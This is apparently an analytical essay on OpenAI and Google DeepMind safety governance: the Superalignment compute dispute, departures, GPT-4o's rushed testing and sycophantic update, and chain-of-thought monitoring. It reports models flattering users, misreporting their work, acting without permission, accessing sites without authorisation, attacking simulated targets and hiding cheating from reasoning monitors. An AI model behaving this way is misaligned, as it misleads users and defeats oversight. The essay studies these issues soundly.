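Google's rules for launches are now more formal. Google DeepMind (2025) began requiring a corporate governance body to approve a safety case, a written argument that safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, before general release of a model with critical capabilities. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company can judge that a release adds little risk if a public model is similarly capable and has weaker safeguards, so a competitor's launch can now make approval easier under a written rule. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research group GovAI, criticises the framework for leaving unclear who can block a deployment and what happens when internal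 teams disagree. Reviewers' independence is also in question. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people into its lobbying and public policy organisation, and that some staff feared this would make the team less able to identify risks in new models.

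## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI's dispute with its safety researchers was over computing power, which they needed for experiments and the company could also use for products and new models. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a large amount of it to research on controlling future AI systems, to be done by a new Superalignment team. Within a year both of the team's leaders had resigned, and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

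### The July 2023 pledge

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, to study how to make superintelligence, meaning hypothetical AI much smarter than any human, do what people intend. Developers at the time relied heavily on human ratings to teach models how to behave. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that this would stop working, because people can't reliably supervise a system much smarter than they are. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems.

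Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its board, and Leike was its head of alignment. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem "over the next four years". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a tweet by Leike saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

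The pledge itself may have been a success for safety researchers, since somebody had to persuade OpenAI's leaders to make it. The public record doesn't show who asked for it or whether anyone resisted. OpenAI also had its own reason to advertise a large number, because the same announcement invited machine learning researchers to apply to join the team.

### What 20% could mean

The word "secured" could cover only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also chips it had on order. OpenAI published no figure for either, and no timetable. According to one source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

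The choice of timetable greatly affects how much compute the team should have received by May 2024, ten months after the announcement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The last column shows the amount due by May 2024 if OpenAI spread each year's share evenly.

| Timetable | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | First 10 months |
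|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 16.7 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 4.2 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.8 |

Under the last timetable, OpenAI's leaders could refuse almost every request for three years and still say they were keeping the promise. The pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, so it would also shrink relative to the company's total compute. If that total doubled every year, it would reach 800 units in the fourth year, and safety research would get 2.5% of it even under the most generous timetable.

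The announcement was also vague about who would receive the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment rather than to the team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. Leaders could therefore count work done elsewhere in the company toward the 20%. The announcement did not say who would measure or release the compute, so the executives who set the ordinary compute budget kept control of it.

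About half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. If so, OpenAI broke its promise under the most generous timetable, but may not have under the other two, because more than three of the four years remained when it dissolved the team. In August 2024, after five US senators had asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Altman loosened it further, describing it as a commitment of at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. That could include work on the safety of products like ChatGPT, which the 2023 announcement had described as separate from the team's research.

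### The November 2023 board crisis

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever voted to fire him and told him the decision. Natasha McCauley, another director who voted to fire Altman, later listed the board's concerns in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra, the concerns included lies and resistance to oversight, and McCauley said directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

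More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned and Altman came back. CNN reported that Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman days earlier, also signed. Leike's name was not on the letter, according to Fast Company Middle East. Altman returned as chief executive within five days of his dismissal.

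No safety researchers at a frontier company have made an exit threat on this scale. The directors had the formal authority to keep Altman out, but they would have been left with almost no staff. The threat was credible because Microsoft had publicly offered to hire anyone who left. The letter was only one of several pressures on the board. Microsoft and other investors wanted Altman back, and many employees had a financial interest in his return because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

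The Superalignment team lost much of its standing because of the crisis. Sutskever lost his board seat, and Fortune (2024) reported that directors with technology and business backgrounds replaced the mostly technical and academic ones who had removed Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on another OpenAI safety team, testified at the Musk trial that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Sutskever officially remained an employee, but Kahn's sources said he never returned to work and did not help direct the team after November. Some earlier reports had said he was still leading it remotely.

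### The refused requests for compute

Kahn's May 21, 2024 article for Fortune has the most detailed account of how the team lost its argument over resources. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's share was far below 20%. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known inside the company as "flex" compute, but managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals to the team, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

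The team still did some research. In December 2023 it published a paper on experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. One source said the shortage of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

According to a summary by OODA Loop, a team member also told TechCrunch that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. That person may also have been one of Kahn's sources, so the two articles may not be independent. Kahn's sources were all anonymous and said they feared losing their jobs or their shares. But their accounts fit what Leike said under his own name, and OpenAI has never published figures that contradict them.

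Five of Kahn's sources said that access to compute got worse after the board crisis, while one said the problems had troubled the team from the start, before Sutskever turned against Altman. If the five are right, Sutskever's loss of standing probably explains many of the refusals, but the other source's account implies that the team was already struggling to get compute when Sutskever, one of its leaders, sat on the board. Comparing the team's quarterly allocations before and after November would show which account is right. Compute was scarce across the industry in 2023, so without figures for other research groups it is hard to say whether OpenAI treated the Superalignment team worse than the others.

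### The departures of May 2024

Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday, May 14, a day after OpenAI unveiled its GPT-4o model. He did not criticise the company. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". AGI here means AI with roughly human-level general ability. Leike announced his resignation the day after Sutskever and explained it that Friday in a series of posts on X.

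Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time and had reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, robustness against attack, effects on society, and the alignment research his own team did. He doubted that OpenAI was on course to get these problems right.

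Jan Leike's complaint about compute was narrower than many retellings suggest. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for a few months, and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He did not mention the 20% pledge or accuse any executive by name. His broadest charge was that OpenAI had for years let its safety culture and processes take "a backseat to shiny products". He ended by urging the employees who had stayed to change the culture, so he was still trying to influence the company through them.

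Kahn counted at least six safety researchers from several teams, besides Leike and Sutskever, who had left in the preceding months. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance and said he had gradually lost trust in OpenAI's leadership. He later estimated that half of the company's AI safety staff had left within several months (Fortune, 2024). His estimate depends on who counts as safety staff, and there is no published list of employees to check it against.

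OpenAI told the remaining members of the Superalignment team, about 25 people by Kahn's count, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. The company told CNN that it had begun to dissolve the team "in recent weeks". If that is accurate, the resignations may not have caused the dissolution, and Leike may have resigned partly because he was already losing his team.

### What Altman and Brockman replied

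Altman answered Leike within hours, agreeing that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and promising that it would. The next day he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer note. They said OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of AGI, had put a great deal of work into releasing GPT-4 safely, and needed to keep improving its safety work as models grew more capable. They said they did not yet know when future systems would reach OpenAI's safety bar for release, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) treated this as their answer to the charge of rushing.

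The note didn't mention compute, the 20% pledge or the refused requests. Kahn took it to mean that OpenAI would prioritize testing the models it was building over theoretical work on future ones. Executives who held that view would have disagreed with the team about how to make AI safe, and could have refused its requests without being indifferent to safety. But that view doesn't answer all of Leike's complaints, because security and monitoring also matter for current models.

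OpenAI's spokesperson told CNN that spreading the team's members across research groups would help the company meet its superalignment goals. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that possibility seriously but granted that critics had reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. The interviews with corporate ethics staff partly support the idea. Separate teams in those studies often struggled to learn what product teams were building, and researchers who sit with model developers would hear about plans earlier. But they would also work for managers with other goals, and no one would have the job of asking for the promised compute.

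Salib (2024), a law professor, argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the departures were themselves a warning. He reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to do this research, so people who believed in the danger would leave only if the company had clearly given up on supporting it. He considered whether the team might have become unnecessary, with its leaders complaining to stay relevant, but rejected this because both men could have moved to prestigious work on making models more capable. Leike, for example, had helped invent the training method that made chatbots useful.

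The reply to the obsolescence theory is persuasive, but the premise about OpenAI is weaker. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May and continued working on similar problems there. A researcher with a good alternative might leave over a moderate difference in support, without believing that OpenAI had abandoned safety altogether. Sutskever's parting statement also fits Salib's argument poorly, unless Sutskever was only being polite or protecting his shares.

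### The exit agreements

OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. It threatened to take back equity they had already earned if they refused to sign or later broke the agreement. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

Vox reported the terms on May 17, the same day as Leike's posts. Altman replied that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, and invited former employees who were worried about their agreements to contact him. A few days later Vox published company documents with his signature that contained terms for cancelling equity. Employees were also angry. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI wrote to former staff to release them from the non-disparagement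 terms, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. It dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and said it would not cancel vested equity.

This is the clearest change that followed the departures. The contracts show what OpenAI's policy had been, and the chief executive publicly admitted that it was wrong. Lawyers might have forced the same change later, because it was doubtful that a court would enforce such terms, but they had not done so before the press reports. Most of the credit belongs to the former employees who took a financial risk and to Kelsey Piper, the journalist they trusted. Leike's resignation drew more attention to the story, though he had not campaigned on the issue.

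OpenAI also gave up little in the reversal, since it said it had never carried out the threat it was withdrawing. Giving the Superalignment team its compute, by contrast, would have taken chips away from other projects. Public embarrassment seems to have been enough to get the contract changed but not to get the team its compute.

### The new committee and the "Right to Warn" letter

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee on May 28, eleven days after Leike's posts. Its members were Altman, three other directors (Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman) and five of OpenAI's technical and policy staff. Its first task was to review the company's safety practices within 90 days. When OpenAI announced the committee, it also said it had begun training its next frontier model. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, on which Altman also sat, so it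 was a weak check on him at first. He left the committee that September, when it became the independent body with power over launches described in OpenAI's current rules.

The resignations may well have prompted the board to act sooner, but only the timing supports this. The board had other reasons to set up the committee, since it was almost entirely new, regulators were paying more attention to AI, and the company was about to train a larger model. A document from before mid-May showing that the board had already planned or rejected such a committee would be better evidence either way.

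On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones signed anonymously. The other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo signed, as did William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team. The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account while governments had little oversight of them. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

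The letter's signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticizing them over risks, to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture of open criticism. Their most demanding request was that companies promise not to retaliate against staff who publicly release confidential information about risks after other channels have failed, though they accepted that staff should protect trade secrets. The limits on employees sharing sensitive information came up again when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

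OpenAI had met part of the first request before the letter appeared. It replied that it had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate was important, and it later published the policy on raising concerns that staff now use. In 2025 California passed a law, SB 53, that protects some employees at frontier companies who report catastrophic risks. The letter probably helped put whistleblowing on the agenda, but many other people lobbied for that law, so the signatories' contribution would be hard to isolate. The signatories did not ask for more compute for safety research or for a veto over launches.

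### Leike's move to Anthropic

Leike began leading a new alignment team at Anthropic in late May 2024, two weeks after resigning. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed him there in August, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. He added that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in the field. He may have been careful about what he said, as departing employees often are, but his statement is evidence that not everyone who worked on alignment at OpenAI shared Leike's view of the company.

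The move may have done little harm to AI safety as a whole, since Leike could continue the research with an employer he preferred. But OpenAI lost a well-informed critic, and a rival gained one of the field's best-known researchers. The departure of Anthropic's founders had the same effect a few years earlier. In Hirschman's terms, Leike tried voice and then used exit, and his exit was more informative than most because he said publicly why he was leaving.

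### Why Leike lost the argument over compute

Leike's title gave him authority over a research programme, but other executives controlled the chips it ran on. He had to ask for them every quarter, and again whenever a new project needed more. Unlike a reviewer, who has to win a launch decision only once, a research leader has to compete with colleagues for budget every quarter.

OpenAI's pledge of computing power should have helped Leike's team, but it was too vague to rely on. It did not say how much the team would receive by any given date, and executives could truthfully say that most of the four years remained. No board committee or outside auditor was responsible for checking progress. Employees could still try to enforce the pledge by going public, but that would have damaged their relations with the people deciding on their next request. A promise of a stated number of chip-hours each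 quarter, with results reported to the board, would have been much harder to put off.

Sutskever's ability to help the team depended on his standing with other leaders, which he lost within a week in November 2023. Kahn's sources said he was the only person on the team with enough political capital to get it compute. Leike's refusal to sign the staff letter can't have helped his relations with Altman, though no published evidence shows that anyone held it against him.

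The team also competed with work that brought in money. ChatGPT had made OpenAI a large consumer business, which needed chips to serve its users as well as to train better models. Fortune (2024) observed in May 2024 that many of OpenAI's newer employees came from product, sales and marketing, while earlier ones had more often come from AI research or safety. Campbell, called as a witness by Musk's lawyers, said at the Musk trial that the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products while she was there. Under cross-examination she agreed that developing commercial products took computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), but the verdict does not establish whether her description of the company was accurate.

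Ethics staff interviewed at other companies struggled to compete with promised increases in revenue because there was no agreed estimate of the harms they worried about. Superalignment had a more extreme version of this problem. Its research was meant to prevent a disaster from systems that did not yet exist, so delaying it by a quarter never seemed to matter much. A manager could have a sensible reason to refuse each request, and the refusals together could still leave the company far short of what it had promised.

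Leike also could not gain much by threatening to resign. In November 2023 the board had faced the loss of nearly everyone who could run the company, while in May 2024 OpenAI lost a small number of people whose absence would not interrupt ChatGPT or the next training run. OpenAI could also reassign the remaining researchers, and most of the public criticism faded from the news within weeks.

### OpenAI's later safety teams

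In late 2024, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for more capable AI. Managers offered the team's members the chance to look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell, who was one of them, saw none that would let her continue the work and left. She also testified that Superalignment ended in late 2024, which conflicts with the company's statements from May 2024.

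In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was VP of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run the safety systems group since 2024, left after the change, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in under two years.

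The disputed reorganisation of the Preparedness team came at the end of the same month. Separate leaders now handle biological and cyber risks and report to Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to studying self-improving AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) set out the case for and against this arrangement. Specialists who work next to engineers may get their warnings acted on more easily than a central team would, but no single group now sees all the risks together.

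Departures alone are weak evidence that safety staff were losing influence, because many of the twelve executives Business Insider counted leaving OpenAI in 2026 came from the business side. OpenAI also slowed the development of Astra in August, after the reorganisation, under a framework that was more specific than the 2023 compute pledge about what the company had to do and when.

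## Testers' doubts about GPT-4o in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, on May 13, 2024, the day before Sutskever announced his departure. Employees had complained before the launch that they had too little time to test the model, but OpenAI went ahead. Eleven months later it released an update to the model, again despite employees' doubts, this time about how the model behaved. The update flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days, and the company later admitted that it should have listened to the employees.

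### One week of testing in May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its months-old Preparedness Framework. Leaders set a launch date in May, and testers compressed the evaluations into a single week, although employees complained. The Washington Post reported this in July 2024, citing three people who feared retaliation and asked for anonymity, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." According to the Sun Journal's reprint, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

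Employees expected GPT-4o to pass the tests, and the Post reported no dangerous result. But employees were dismayed that leaders seemed to treat the tests as an afterthought. If a bad result could not have changed the launch, this would be what Ali and colleagues call means–ends decoupling.

A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, told the Post that he had seen that time would be tight and had gone to company leaders, including Murati, in April. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

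The fallback plan was a modest success for informal influence. The launch date was fixed, but the representative could still negotiate over which version OpenAI would launch. Under the plan, even an alarming result would have led OpenAI to swap the model rather than postpone the launch.

The representative thought a week was enough for the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and said his team did not want to repeat it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for staff. She added that it had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The only dispute about the length of the testing is whether it was enough. Andrew Strait, a former ethics and policy researcher at Google DeepMind,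 told the Post that outsiders have no meaningful assurance that companies follow their internal policies or use credible methods.

Held also promised more time for testing. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. A company spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that such descriptions were not "very fair" and that OpenAI's safety practices were still rigorous. If the Financial Times was right, the promise lasted less than a year. Held also hadn't specified how much time testers would get, so they had no minimum period to hold the company to.

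### How OpenAI checked updates to ChatGPT

OpenAI updates the model behind ChatGPT by testing many small changes to its training separately and then combining them. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that each finished candidate model then went through.

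| Check | What it covered | Result for the April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on prepared sets of questions | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt | Some said its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | No test for flattery |
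| A/B trial | Ratings and usage from a small number of users | Users liked it |

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval.

Staff called the expert spot checks "vibe checks". The people who did them knew OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, but they also relied on taste. The team in charge, Model Behavior, was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, not safety research. Like many safety researchers, its members could advise against a launch but not stop it.

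### The April 2025 update

The update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change rewarded the model for the kinds of answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

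*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times, reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, did best in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The Model Behavior team thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language.

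OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

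OpenAI first explained the failure the next day in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. In a fuller review on May 2, OpenAI wrote that it had weighed good test results against the "subjective flags" of its expert testers, had launched because trial users liked the model, and had made "the wrong call". This is strong evidence that the testers had objected and that the company had overruled them, since OpenAI could have blamed the tests without mentioning its own staff's doubts.

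The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. In that case, OpenAI's review makes the warning sound vaguer than it was, and the decision to ignore it more excusable. The employees were speaking with hindsight, though, and the channel's messages from before April 24 would show how specific the warning was.

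### Why the favourable numbers won

The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. But overruling a tester's hunch is not always a mistake, because experienced designers probably dislike something about many harmless updates, and a company that stopped for every complaint would release very little. It is harder to judge how much a good trial result should have reassured anyone.

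Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten is too flattering, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flattering updates and 40% of the others. Out of 100 updates, they would flag 8 flattering ones and 36 others, so a flagged update would have about an 18% chance of being too flattering. A manager might assume that flattering updates are only a third as likely as others to do well with trial users, and so lower the estimate to about 7% after a good trial and launch. But if flattering updates are actually twice as likely to do well, because people like flattery, the same result should raise the estimate to about 31%.

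HH's trial was poor evidence against the testers' doubt because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and also used users' approval to judge whether the training had worked. The company acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect the problem.

The trial result was also favorable on a measure that product leaders already cared about. Nick Turley, who oversaw the April update and became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the chatbot. He said this was controversial at the time because researchers had cared more about whether a demonstration impressed people. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure, while the Model Behavior team had no comparable figure for flattery.

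OpenAI could have measured HH's sycophancy before the launch. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work had not become part of the launch process. A bad sycophancy score would have given the testers a number to counter the one that favoured launching. The best chance to stop HH may have come months earlier, when staff were deciding which tests to run by default.

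The same preference for measurable gains affected the rollback of HH. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. But GG was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding, and according to the Times, OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. HH was available for only about four days, so withdrawing it could have prevented few of these crises.

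### The new launch rule

In its May 2 review, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve each model's behaviour before launch and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to spot checks, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release.

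The rule made informal advice a formal ground for stopping a launch, but only after the harm had occurred. Decision-makers, who had been free to ignore Model Behavior's unease, now had to consider it in the safety review. OpenAI did not give the testers a veto. The review doesn't specify who approves a model's behaviour, how strong a doubt has to be to block a launch, or who settles a disagreement with the product team. An executive could follow the rule and still conclude that the testers' doubts were too weak.

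Users' complaints forced OpenAI to withdraw HH, but the testers probably influenced the remedy. The Times described the company's main takeaway as the need for a better test, which would have been the obvious lesson even if nobody had objected beforehand. But OpenAI also promised to act on qualitative signals, which makes most sense as a response to testers who had been right. Their objections didn't stop the release of HH, but may have made later objections more likely to succeed.

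The measure that had favoured HH stayed important. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and outside experts found it safer for people in distress. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Testers with doubts about a warmer version could now have cited a rule, but they would also have been arguing against a company-wide target.

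### Has the rule stopped a release?

The best evidence that it has came nearly 17 months after the review, on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the Astra model whose development it had slowed in August. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

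Like HH, GPT-6.1 Astra had improvements that OpenAI wanted to sell. It was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that Jain told the Associated Press the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while the Journal said OpenAI had scrapped the release. Both descriptions are reasonable, because OpenAI dropped this version but planned to build later ones on the same base model.

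The decision shows that bad behaviour can stop a release at OpenAI even when a model is more capable. Deception was also on the 2025 list of blocking concerns, but the link between that rule and the decision is an inference. The case did not test the most demanding part of the rule, the promise to respect qualitative doubts even when the numbers are favourable. In 2025 the testers had only a feeling, and the numbers were favourable, while the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 had poor scores on alignment tests. OpenAI had built many more such tests by then. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, includes evaluations of deception, hallucination and conversations about mental health. Better measurement may have contributed more to the decision than the promise did.

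OpenAI was also under unusual outside pressure. The week before the announcement, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the day after the announcement. Releasing a model that was more likely to go beyond its instructions would have been embarrassing that week, even if no researcher had objected.

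Any good publicity from the decision came with drawbacks for OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, pointed out that the decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Investors also seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Jackson credited OpenAI for the choice but objected that a private company should not make it alone, since competitors might release their own models anyway. The same objection applies to the 2025 rule, because OpenAI wrote the rule and can decide when to apply it.

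OpenAI has released other models despite known problems with their behaviour. Micah Carroll, who leads its preparedness work on self-improving AI, publicly called GPT-6 "an important decrease in monitorability", meaning people could learn less about what it was doing. The Stack reported that OpenAI released the model in September anyway. On the day OpenAI called off GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real.

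OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that by OpenAI's account it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Mowshowitz already considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned, so similar scores were not very reassuring. GPT-6.1 had also fallen short, partly because it reported its actions less honestly. OpenAI may have judged the decline in GPT-6.2 to be smaller, or cared more about the other problem, the model's habit of acting without permission.

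## The agreement to keep models' written reasoning readable

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A second AI system can read this text and flag signs that the model is about to misbehave. Since early 2025, safety researchers have tried to persuade companies not to train models in ways that make the text less informative. They wanted to change how several competing companies train all their models, whereas the testers who doubted the GPT-4o update wanted to change one launch. Few of the researchers had authority over training at even one of these companies.

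### Why grading the reasoning can spoil it

When reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, a grader mainly rewards good results, such as a correct answer or working software. If the grader never sees the chain of thought, writing down a plan to cheat doesn't lower the model's reward.

If the company also deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and training may reinforce either. Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that strong pressure of this kind could teach a model to keep misbehaving while leaving its intentions out of its reasoning. The company would then know less about what its model was doing, even though the reasoning looked cleaner.

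### From OpenAI's own rule to a joint paper

OpenAI had a rule about written reasoning before its researchers advised anyone else. In 2024 it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, with the chain of thought hidden from users. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company hid it mainly because it might later feel pressure to train the text to look presentable if users could read it. A secondary reason was to stop other companies from training their own models on it. Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI has since tried not to supervise the reasoning. He gave this account in September 2026, days after critics had accused OpenAI of endangering readable reasoning, so he had an incentive to stress the safety motive.

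The March 2025 paper gave other companies a reason to copy the rule. Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of OpenAI's most advanced model during a training run. GPT-4o caught cheating on coding tasks much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. The researchers advised developers against training directly on the reasoning of frontier models. *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that month, expressed the hope that avoiding such training would become standard in the industry.

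In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) turned one company's advice into a joint position. Tomek Korbak then worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, so neither lead author had a say in how any company trained its models. Both later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them in October 2026.

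Their co-authors were better placed to influence the companies. Of the 41 authors, eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic, and each company had one of the three joint senior authors. Pachocki and Mark Chen, another of OpenAI's research leaders, both signed. The paper is an unusual example of informal influence because some of the people it was meant to persuade had helped write it. But the authors signed as individuals. According to a note on the first page, the paper does not necessarily represent their employers' views, so it did not commit any company to anything.

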